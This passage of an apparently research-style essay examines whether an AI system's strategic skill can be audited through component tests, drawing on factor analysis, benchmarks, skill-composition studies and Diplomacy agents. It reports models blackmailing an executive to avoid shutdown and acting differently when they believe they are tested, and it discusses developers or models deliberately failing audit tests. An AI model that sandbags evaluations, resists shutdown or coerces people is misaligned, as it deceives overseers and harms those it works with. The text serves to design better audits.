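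The developer can also adapt to the auditor's rule. Suppose the auditor approves any system whose average is below 0.6. The developer of system B could train it to fail the self-location test, lowering that score from 0.7 to 0.1 and the average from 0.70 to 0.55. The auditor would then approve B, but a user who supplied self-location would raise the product of its scores to 0.343, the same as with that help before the training. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the rule before the tests and requiring a system to meet it both alone and with its weakest component supplied.

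## Whether the components are separate abilities

System A, with three high scores and one very low one, is a made-up example to illustrate the arithmetic. Whether a real system could have such uneven scores depends on how closely the four abilities are correlated. If every system that predicts individuals well is equally good at mapping, leverage and self-location, three of the four tests are redundant.

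### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. He proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain this. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a method for finding a small number of hidden abilities, or factors, that could explain the correlations between tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to language models, treating them as the test-takers, and divides the variation in each test's scores into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test.

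The simplest version has one factor:

score on a test = *λ* × *g* + specific part

All scores, including *g*, are on a scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The number *λ* is the test's loading, and its square is the share of the test's variation that *g* explains. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for predicting individuals, 0.8 for mapping organizations, 0.7 for finding leverage points and 0.6 for self-location. The correlations would then be:

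| | Mapping | Leverage | Self-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mapping | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Leverage | | | 0.42 |

A tester observes only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. Here, the squared loading for predicting individuals is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The four squared loadings average 0.575, so *g* explains 57.5% of the variation in the scores.

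Real correlations are never this neat, so analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses parallel analysis, a common method. The researchers generated 500 sets of random numbers, each the same size as their real data, and kept a factor only if it was larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random sets.

Many studies of AI use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, called the first component. The percentage it explains depends on the number of tests as well as their correlations. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) ÷ *K* of the variation. This is 25% for four unrelated tests and 62.5% for four tests with correlations of 0.5.

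### Two extreme results

If one factor explained nearly all the variation in both the four components and tests of general ability, the separate scores would add little. A developer would also seem unable to limit one component of a model without limiting all its other abilities, so a materials model that could plan a year of experiments could probably also understand the safety officer.

That second conclusion is less certain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical pattern from *g* as a single capacity that causes the pattern. Houses with more bedrooms tend to have more bathrooms, but a builder can still put up a house with six bedrooms and one bathroom. Correlations among existing AI systems likewise reflect how developers have built them so far. The company with the materials model is proposing to build one differently, so it needs to know what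 an intervention would do.

At the other extreme, tests with the same label might not correlate at all. The label would then not refer to a single ability, and a system that failed one test of predicting individuals could easily pass another. An auditor could report only that the system had failed that particular test.

### What happened with people

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into mechanical, abstract and social kinds. By social intelligence he meant the ability to understand and manage people, which is close to strategic knowledge. A popular test of social intelligence appeared in 1926. Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the evidence in 1937 and concluded that the test depended so heavily on skill with words and ideas that it could hardly distinguish social intelligence from abstract intelligence.

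*History, Her Story*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that most serious specialists in mental testing had dismissed social intelligence by 1960. It also calls the 1926 test of social intelligence ill-conceived, so the problem may have been the test rather than the idea. A written quiz about how technicians behave could go wrong in the same way, because it would also measure reading and general reasoning.

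Theory of mind may itself be several abilities. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of theory of mind tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. In all three groups, people who did well on one test were hardly more likely to do well on another. Among the adults, the correlations between tests ran from −0.115 to 0.125.

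The tests were deliberately varied, so a more closely related set might have correlated more strongly. In *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) tested this by giving 207 American undergraduates five measures. In one story test, the students answered questions about what characters believed about each other's beliefs, and in another, they explained why a character had said something untrue or ironic. They also identified emotions from photographs of eyes, described what two animated triangles were doing, and rated their own ability to see other people's points of view. The ten correlations between the measures ranged from −0.03 to 0.27, and the highest was between the two story tests. The researchers could interpret one factor, formed by these two tests and the triangles task, but not a second.

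The correlations are low partly because the tests are unreliable. If a test's questions agree poorly with one another, its total score is noisy, and noise lowers correlations. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For the two story tests, with reliabilities of 0.48 and 0.69, it raises the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.47. For the eyes test and the test about untrue or ironic remarks, it raises the correlation from 0.08 to about 0.21. Montgomery and colleagues warn about low reliability but do not report these corrected figures, which are rough. Even the corrected correlations are well below what one would expect from several measures of one ability.

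Larger collections of data also show weak correlations between tests. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports an average correlation of only 0.089 between the eyes test and the test about untrue or ironic remarks, across 27 samples. Researchers also sometimes use the same test to measure different things. *Mindreading quality versus quantity* notes that some studies use the animated triangles to measure anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things.

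These numbers can't be applied directly to AI. Nearly all adults understand that other people can have false beliefs, so the tests measure small differences among fairly competent people. Montgomery and colleagues chose a narrow age range partly because older children do better than younger ones at almost everything, which makes unrelated tests look connected. Language models differ from one another far more than undergraduates do, and researchers usually analyse old and new models together.

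### One factor for most benchmarks

Earlier studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two of these studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation.

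Most analyses from 2025 and 2026 also find one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted a set of leaderboard benchmarks, though it left some correlation unexplained between tests of similar content, such as mathematics. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used a large sample, and parallel analysis supported a single factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one large factor and two smaller ones that also exceeded what chance would produce.

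| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Not given | Not given | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, the first component of human test scores typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. The higher share for language models does not show that their abilities are more unified than people's. As Krakauer explains, the early models in such a sample are bad at everything and the late ones are good at everything, which raises all the correlations. Developers also train their models on much the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

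Comparing only models from the same period reduces the effect of time. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, and with four models the first component must explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Krakauer calls the result provisional, though it might mean that newer models are more specialized.

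A general factor also depends on which tests go into the analysis. Krakauer's five core benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, so their 90% doesn't measure how well a model judges the mood of a group. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one visual reasoning test correlated at only 0.09 with models' average on standard benchmarks, although their three new kinds of test together correlated at 0.86. An ability can therefore be mostly unrelated to the general factor and go unnoticed until somebody tests for it.

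### AwarenessBench

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the four components because it includes social tests. Its 14,381 items cover 15 abilities, which the researchers call functions and group into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What its tests ask of a model | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | List the facts it used, match its confidence to its accuracy, rate its own thinking | Self-location |
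| Self-awareness | Know which questions it can answer, recognize what a model cannot do, recognize its own writing, give stable answers about itself | Self-location |
| Social awareness | Follow false beliefs, understand implied meanings, judge what is acceptable in a given country, read social cues | Predicting individuals |
| Situational awareness | Work out causes, spot misuse, plan, tell training from tests and real use | Partly self-location |

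None of the 15 functions involves mapping an organization or choosing whom to approach. The planning test, for example, is about stacking coloured blocks.

Most functions have a score from 0 to 100 based on accuracy. The overall score averages the functions within each dimension and then gives the four dimensions equal weight. Li and colleagues tested 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, so none is current. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. Every model beat random guessing on most functions. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on two functions, listing the facts used to solve a problem and giving stable answers to questions such as the model's favourite ice cream.

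The comparison with people used 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Each answered a subset of 153 questions, which could take up to five hours. The engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. The best model's lead of 0.1 over the engineers means very little, especially since the researchers left two functions out of the human test and assigned people a score of 100% on two others after a pilot with three participants.

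Li and colleagues report that the median model did much worse than people on metacognition and self-awareness, but beat the best human group on social awareness by 26.9%. They also report that it beat people on only one function, telling training apart from tests and real use. These results are hard to reconcile, because that function is not part of social awareness.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark tests functions one at a time and cannot capture long, complex situations that require several at once. They would also like much larger human groups. The benchmark also doesn't suit some special-purpose models, which matters for domain restriction. *Centaur*, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, answered a three-option question about someone going fishing by reciting the alphabet. A materials model might do the same, and its low score would show only that it was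 bad at taking tests.

### Are the four dimensions distinct?

Li and colleagues argue that the dimensions need separate measurement, partly because the models' scores varied more within each dimension (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than overall (6.5). But an average nearly always varies less than the scores that go into it, because high scores partly offset low ones. The size of the difference depends on how strongly the scores are correlated.

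For four scores with the same standard deviation *σ* and the same correlation *ρ*, the sum has a variance of 4*σ*² + 12*ρσ*². The 12 arises because each of the four scores pairs with three others. Dividing by 4² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (*σ*² ÷ 4) × (1 + 3*ρ*)

If the four dimensions were unrelated, *ρ* would be 0 and their average would have half the standard deviation of each dimension. Even if all four had the largest reported standard deviation, 9.6, the average's would be only 4.8. The reported figure is 6.5, so the dimensions must be positively correlated. With a typical *σ* of 8, *ρ* would be about 0.55.

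The appendix gives each model's score on each dimension, which allows a closer estimate. The correlations in this table are calculated from those scores, and Li and colleagues do not report them.

| Dimension | Standard deviation | Correlation with self-awareness | With social awareness | With situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 7.4 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Self-awareness | 12.6 | | 0.74 | 0.45 |
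| Social awareness | 6.8 | | | 0.61 |
| Situational awareness | 11.9 | | | |

All six correlations are positive, averaging about 0.42, and the first principal component explains about 59% of the variation. The appendix scores cover only 11 of the 15 functions. The only self-awareness function they include is knowing which questions the model can answer, so the correlation of 0.74 applies only to that test.

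For the full benchmark, the standard deviations of 7.4 and 6.8 still hold, because the appendix includes every metacognition and social function. One of the other two must be 9.6, and the last must lie between 6.8 and 9.6. Together with the reported 6.5 for the overall score, these values imply an average correlation between 0.47 and 0.63. This range is also a new calculation, and 18 models are too few for a precise estimate. With 18 models, a single correlation must exceed about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and only two of the six in the table do.

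The dimensions therefore overlap a good deal but are not identical. An average correlation of 0.5 means that one dimension typically accounts for a quarter of the variation in another. The case for separate abilities is weaker than the comparison of standard deviations suggests, but a model could still be strong in one dimension and weak in another.

Li and colleagues also argue that awareness is distinct from general ability. Their main example is a pair of models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, which have almost the same rating on a chatbot leaderboard but a reported difference of 24.2 points in overall awareness. That figure must be wrong, because the highest and lowest models are only 20.3 points apart, and DeepSeek-R1, at 64.2, is only 18.4 points above the lowest. On the 11 functions in the appendix, the two models differ by 17.0 points.

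A gap of 17 points is still large, but the pair was chosen because it showed the biggest difference, and even two strongly correlated scores will produce some pairs like that. The correlation across all 18 models would be better evidence.

### Labels that hide different abilities

The dimensions may not be single abilities either. Correlations between individual functions ranged from −0.70 to 0.91. Three functions correlated negatively with most of the others, and two of them belong to metacognition. Averaging negatively correlated tests produces a score that doesn't measure a single ability, which could be why metacognition has the weakest correlations in the table.

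The design of these tests may explain some of the negative results. In one, a model solves a problem and then lists the facts it needed, but the researchers score the list only if the answer was correct. Strong models are therefore scored on harder problems than weak models are. In the other, a model rates its own thinking on a questionnaire, so a model that rates itself highly gets a high score whether or not the rating is accurate.

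An auditor could look for the same problem in the four components. Suppose the auditor has two tests of predicting individuals, one based on survey answers and one based on stories about false beliefs, and two tests of mapping organizations. If the labels are good, the two tests of predicting individuals should agree with each other more than either agrees with the mapping tests. This comparison applies the convergent and discriminant checks to several components at once. None of the analyses described here makes it for all four components, so nobody yet knows whether the four-part split would pass.

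### Reading an uneven set of scores

Knowing the correlations would help an auditor decide how surprising an uneven result is. Suppose a general model scores two standard deviations above average on three components. If all the correlations are 0.5, its expected score on the fourth is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and about one in 35 such models would score average or lower. If the correlations are 0.9, the expected score rises to 1.9, and an average or lower score would be almost impossible unless something unusual had happened.

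A domain-restricted system may score unusually low because the restriction worked, because it misunderstood the test, or because it recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. Strong correlations between component scores among ordinary models make all three explanations more likely than chance, but they do not help the auditor choose between them.

Training experiments would be more informative. A developer could train two models on the same data, except with a large body of text about people and organizations removed for one of them, and then give both the same tests. If the filtered model did much worse on the four components but equally well on chemistry, that would be good evidence that developers can hold back strategic knowledge separately. If it did worse on both, the filter might have removed something that chemistry needs, or just too much text. To distinguish these explanations,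 the developer would have to train a third model with an equal amount of text on other subjects removed.

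## Whether strong components make a competent strategist

Even if an auditor had four trustworthy scores for the materials model, each score would measure only one ability. To get its furnace time over the safety officer's objection, the model would have to use those abilities together while the officer reacted. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand this kind of skill by studying its parts separately.

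### The case against taking judgment apart

In *Political Judgement*, a talk for BBC radio, the political theorist Isaiah Berlin (1957) asked what it means to be good at politics. In the version the New York Review of Books published in 1996, he answers that successful statesmen do not need more facts or better theories than other people. Their gift is for "synthesis rather than analysis". They see a mass of changing, overlapping details as one pattern and sense what they can do with it, much as parents know their children or conductors know their orchestras.

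Berlin's examples are rulers. Emperor Joseph II of Austria was probably cleverer and much better read than Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. The Roman emperor Claudius may have known many more facts than Augustus. Yet Bismarck and Augustus were far better at getting what they wanted.

Berlin also explains why research could not replace this gift. A statesman in a crisis could ask experts to collect similar cases from history and work out what they have in common. But the common features would be few and vague, and the experts would have discarded whatever made this crisis different, which may be what matters most. There is seldom time for such research anyway, just as a driver who reaches a rickety bridge in a hurry cannot stop to calculate whether it will hold.

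If Berlin is right, component tests could mislead an auditor in both directions. A system with high scores might be like Claudius, who knew a great deal and achieved little, in which case the scores would be a false alarm. The company in the battery example should worry more about a system like Augustus, which has modest scores but does remarkably well with what it has.

Berlin's essay is also somewhat encouraging for the company. Berlin argues that scientists do not need political judgment for their work and that their training often weakens that judgment. Domain restriction depends on a similar separation between scientific ability and skill with people.

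The essay's evidence is weak, however. Berlin picked the statesmen after history had shown who succeeded, and among many rulers who gamble, some will win by luck. The research on formulas and expert judgment is also a reason for caution, since experts who trusted their overall impressions often predicted worse than a simple sum. Berlin also describes Bismarck's gift as using experience and observation to guess successfully how things would turn out, and testers can score such guesses. He agrees that people should isolate and inspect whatever they can, and doubts only that this will help them much in politics.

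The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a related argument about chess in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). A clever player could teach a stupid one every rule, tactic and maxim, and the stupid player could learn to recite them all but might still lose, because he fails to see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist of knowing facts about it.

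Ryle's argument is a stronger objection to a quiz on the principles of negotiation than to tests of the four components. The components are mostly abilities, and his argument is compatible with a large ability consisting of smaller ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that later philosophers have disputed even the narrower claim. Carl Ginet pointed out that people act on facts without considering them. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because they know that this opens the door, but they need not think about it, so the endless series never starts. In a harder case, an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but might still be unable to swim.

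Carlotta Pavese argues that a person who knows how to swim has a practical representation of the task, similar to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. On this view, the ability to do something complex does depend on the ability to do its parts. But it also depends on how the parts are combined, which none of the four component tests measures directly.

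### Predicting a whole from its parts

A tester can predict a skill from its parts even if people exercise it as a whole. Good drivers do not think about their eyesight, reaction time and knowledge of road signs in turn, but a licensing office can still turn away an applicant who cannot see the road. The prediction needs a stable relation between the parts and the whole, but it does not need to describe how the driver thinks.

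A rough way to write this down is:

success = what the component scores predict + skill at joining the components + luck

Berlin is then claiming that skill at joining the components matters a lot in politics. An experiment could show whether it does, and how much. The eyesight test works because no other ability can make up for a driver being blind. If a system can make up for a weak component by joining the others well, a low score on that component is much less reassuring.

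### Two skills that fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) measures skill at joining in a setting simple enough to define everything exactly. The researchers taught language models small skills, such as shifting a row of digits to the left, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another skill swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Each skill is a block of 20 learned vectors that the researchers place before the input, leaving the model itself unchanged. The study defines two kinds of accuracy:

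*P*(A) = probability that the model, given skill A and input *x*, answers *T*_A(*x*)

*C*(A→B) = probability that the model, given both skills and input *x*, answers *T*_B(*T*_A(*x*))

*T*_A(*x*) is the correct result of applying skill A to *x*, *P*(A) is the standalone accuracy, and *C*(A→B) is the combined accuracy. If combining two skills added no difficulty and their errors were independent, the combined accuracy would be *P*(A) × *P*(B), so two skills with 90% accuracy each would have a combined accuracy of 81%.

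The researchers tested each pair of skills with one call and with two. In the single call, the model received both skills and had to give the final answer immediately. With two calls, it applied the first skill and wrote out the result, which became the input for the second skill.

| Task | Model | Accuracy in one call | Accuracy in two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
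| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Editing records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Editing records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Editing records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill failed. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%.

Training skills together improved their combined accuracy, but mostly for the exact skills trained together. When the researchers retrained each skill alongside other skills, typical combined accuracy on two of the models rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. It fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when they replaced those other skills with new versions that did the same job, even though each new version was at least 90% accurate alone. Adjusting a skill to repair a failed pair could also damage that skill, unless the researchers kept training it separately.

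High scores on individual components do not guarantee that a model can combine them, but writing down one intermediate result was almost always enough to fix this. An auditor who asked the materials model for a complete plan in one answer might therefore see it fail, while a short program could get the plan from the same model. The program would prompt the model to identify who really decides about furnace time, insert the answer into a second prompt about how that person reacts to requests, and then prompt it for what to do. A fair test has to include a program like this.

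The models were small and the tasks artificial, and the weakness may partly come from storing skills as blocks of vectors. When the researchers used written instructions with worked examples instead, the largest model did about as well in one call as in two on 17 of 29 pairs. The researchers also always supplied the right skills in the right order. In an office, working out which question to ask first may be most of the difficulty, so the success of the two-call method does not refute Berlin.

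### Whether training teaches joining

Examples of the separate skills can even make a model worse at combining them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 open models prompts with examples of two simple tasks and of the two combined. In one pair, the first task was to replace words with their opposites and the second was to swap their order, so the correct combined answer for "Rich Humble" would be "Proud Poor". Adding examples of the combined task raised accuracy on it, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. The models often did just one of the two tasks, apparently because they matched the question to whichever kind of example was most common.

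Training has a more lasting effect than examples in a prompt. Most recent studies use reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model when its final answer is correct. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single steps with training on whole sequences. A single step might be inserting 4 into the list [1, 2, 3]. A sequence might be inserting 4 at position 2, deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3], counting positions from 0.

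Models trained on single steps got better at single steps but improved little or not at all on sequences. Models trained on sequences improved a lot on sequences and generally matched the first group on single steps. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. Every model handled the single steps of these tasks easily, but the scores of models trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the full task.

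He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors build up, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete ten steps correctly 60% of the time and thirty steps only 21% of the time. Earlier steps also lead to situations that a model trained on separate steps has never seen. The safety officer's second reply is one such situation, because it depends on what the system did after the first.

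*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. Training on individual skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but models that had learned two skills usually failed on problems that required combining them.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Their models already knew a set of functions that transform strings of letters. With reinforcement learning, the models learned to apply new combinations of these functions, including combinations of more functions than in training. Ordinary training to predict the next piece of text, using the same data, did not have this effect. The results probably differ from *OMEGA*'s because Yuan and colleagues rewarded models for combining skills, while *OMEGA* trained each skill separately.

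Other work supports that explanation. *Composition-RL* (2026) added problems made of two linked parts to models' training, then tested them on problems with three. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for the smallest model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for the largest. But a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes gets the answer right. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), with reinforcement learning alone, models stayed below 3% accuracy when they had to apply four string functions in a row. After a warm-up on combined examples, they scored about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

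Combining skills also includes choosing the right method for a problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles using one or both of two methods, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. A model taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% on harder puzzles, even after reinforcement learning. A model taught both at first chose between them at random, then learned which method suited which puzzle and reached at least 95%. The researchers saw no entirely new methods.

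How a task's steps are arranged also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to handle new arrangements of the steps, but some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

Yuan and colleagues also found that models that learned to combine skills on one task could combine skills on a different one without practicing combinations there, provided they already knew the separate skills. This matters for domain restriction because a materials model that can plan a year of experiments has had plenty of practice at combining steps. If this transfer also happens outside string puzzles, the model would need only the separate pieces of knowledge about people, which it could combine using a skill learned from chemistry. An auditor should therefore not rely on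 such a model being bad at combining knowledge to keep it safe.

### Who won Cicero's games

Diplomacy is a board game that requires several strategic abilities at once. Seven players each control a European power and compete for supply centres, which are regions that count as points. They negotiate before every turn and then submit their moves, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A good player has to predict whether an ally will keep a promise, work out who is secretly cooperating, and identify the player whose change of side would matter most. The game hardly tests self-location, because the rules tell all the players which power they are.

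In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level. Cicero combined a language model with planning algorithms, connecting them through inferences about the other players' beliefs and intentions (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). On a website where people play the game, it scored more than twice the human average and, according to Meta, ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Journalists credited it with a talent for negotiation and trickery.

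Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether negotiation had won those games. They had Cicero play 180 games against itself, with only three of the seven copies able to send messages in each game. Depending on the game, the messages were in ordinary language, covered only moves, or were drawn at random from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

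Games among copies of one program do not show how well it persuades people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games with human players. They recorded each player's planned moves before the negotiations and compared them with the final moves. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, the researchers counted that as persuasion by England. Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the humans, and they could reliably tell which player it was.

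Cicero therefore seems to have won mainly by choosing good moves, and in this game its planning made up for its weakness in conversation. It still needed some understanding of people, because good moves depend on what the other players are about to do. A tester who judged its persuasion by its victories would have rated it too highly, while a test of persuasion alone would have made Cicero look like a weaker opponent than it was.

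### Language models at the same board

Cicero needed a lot of special training, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without any. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. The scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers to everyday questions. General ability, measured this way, explains about 42% of the variation in the scores. Some of the rest is luck, since individual games vary a lot, and some may be strategic skill that the ratings don't measure.

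In the same set-up, a strength in one area may have become a handicap. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could negotiate, but its lead shrank to 0.65 points and was no longer statistically significant when everyone could. The other players had unusually friendly relations with o3 even when its army was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations kept it from taking its allies' territory. They did not test whether the two leads differ significantly. If their explanation is right, adding up separate scores for diplomacy and tactics would have overestimated how well o3 would do.

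Integrated scores depend on prompting, as component scores do. Models wasted many turns leaving their units in place. A forceful prompt telling models to attack raised one small model's record from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. An auditor who saw only the first ten games might have called the model a poor strategist.

Duffy and colleagues also replayed single moments instead of whole games, which took about one-eightieth as much text. In one replay, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change that. Sincere apologies and lies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these and improved relations more than twice as much. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, so these results may hold only for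 that model.

A win does not show which ability produced it. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to identify tactics in players' messages, such as reassuring other players about their position, and compares the use of each tactic with success in the game. This comparison could suggest which components matter, although winning players may use certain tactics because they are already ahead.

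### A company with planted clues

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in office scenarios, which are closer to the battery laboratory than Diplomacy is. In the best-known scenario, a model that managed email for an invented company learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

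The scenario required all four components. A model had to recognize that the shutdown applied to it, that this executive was behind the decision, that the affair gave it leverage, and that the executive would want to keep the affair secret. But the researchers had planted the clues, and the prompt told the model which system it was. They acknowledged that putting so many important facts close together may have made blackmail unusually obvious. The scenario tested whether a model would combine these facts and act on them, not whether it could find them among a year of routine messages.

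The blackmail experiment measured willingness as well as ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, hardly ever used blackmail in such scenarios, but this is no evidence that it understood the emails less well than Opus 4. It often stated that it might be in a test. In one version of the experiment, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of the runs where it stated that it was a test. A simulation meant to measure competence should therefore give models a harmless goal that they have no reason to refuse.

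### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures the components separately and then checks whether they predict success in a strategic setting. An experiment that did would need several dozen models. Ordinary models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so some of the models should be trained to have uneven abilities, for example by leaving text about people out of their training data.

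Testers would score every model on the four components and on general ability, using tests without social content to measure general ability. The table by Li and colleagues is a start, but it lacks mapping and leverage. Testers would then publish a predicted ranking before running any simulations, so they could not adjust the formula afterwards.

The simulations would take place in invented offices that no model has seen. A model's goal might be to get a meeting room that a colleague also wants. The colleagues would react to the model's actions, and the useful clues would be scattered among hundreds of irrelevant messages. Each model would play many times in several offices.

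Rank correlation measures how well a predicted ranking matches the real one. For *n* models without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Five invented models show how it works:

| Model | Rank in the simulations | Predicted from general ability | Predicted from the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 2 |
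| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 8 for general ability and 2 for the components, so the rank correlations are 0.6 and 0.9. Five models are far too few for a real experiment, because a random ranking would reach 0.9 or more one time in 24.

Comparing component scores with general ability is essential because the scores can correlate with success without adding any information about strategy. Suppose general ability has an ordinary correlation of 0.65 with success, as in Duffy's games, and 0.8 with the average component score. The component average would then correlate with success at 0.65 × 0.8, or 0.52, even if it added nothing to general ability. A company or an auditor could easily mistake that correlation for proof that the component tests work. If the component average instead correlated with success at 0.75, it and general ability together would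 explain about 57% of the variation in success, compared with 42% for general ability alone.

The same data could test Berlin's claim. Some models will do better in the simulations than their component scores predict. If this is luck, those models should do no better than predicted in a second, unrelated set of offices. If they do better than predicted again, they probably have a skill that the component tests don't measure. It might be a gift for synthesis or something more ordinary, such as patience, and the testers would have to look for it.

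### Supplying one component at a time

In the last stage, testers would look for each model's bottleneck, the missing ability that holds it back. They would give the model the correct answer for one component and see how much its results improved. They could supply a true map of the office, accurate predictions of how each colleague will respond, or a plain statement of which system the model is and what is happening around it. Supplying leverage is harder, because naming the best action reveals most of the plan. A tool that calculates the effects of actions from the map and predictions would be better.

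Supplying only one component at a time can miss the problem. In the seven-person office, lacking either the map or the predictions was enough to send a model to the head instead of the administrator. For a model that lacks both, the results of help would be:

| What the testers supply | Whom the model approaches | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Head | 20% |
| Map of the office | Head | 20% |
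| Predictions of the people | Head | 20% |
| Both | Administrator | 45% |

Neither kind of help makes a difference alone, so a tester who tried them separately might conclude that neither mattered. Four components give 16 combinations, including no help at all, and a careful tester would try them all.

If a model still failed with everything supplied, it would probably be struggling to combine the pieces. The testers could then add a fixed sequence of questions, like the two calls that worked for the digit skills. They should also give some models an equal amount of irrelevant text, because longer prompts alone can change the results. Even correct help can lower accuracy, as the examples did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

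Such an experiment looks affordable. Duffy and colleagues paid between $15 and $250 to test a model in 20 games. At those prices, testing 40 models under all 16 conditions would cost between $9,600 and $160,000, though office simulations with long email archives might cost more.

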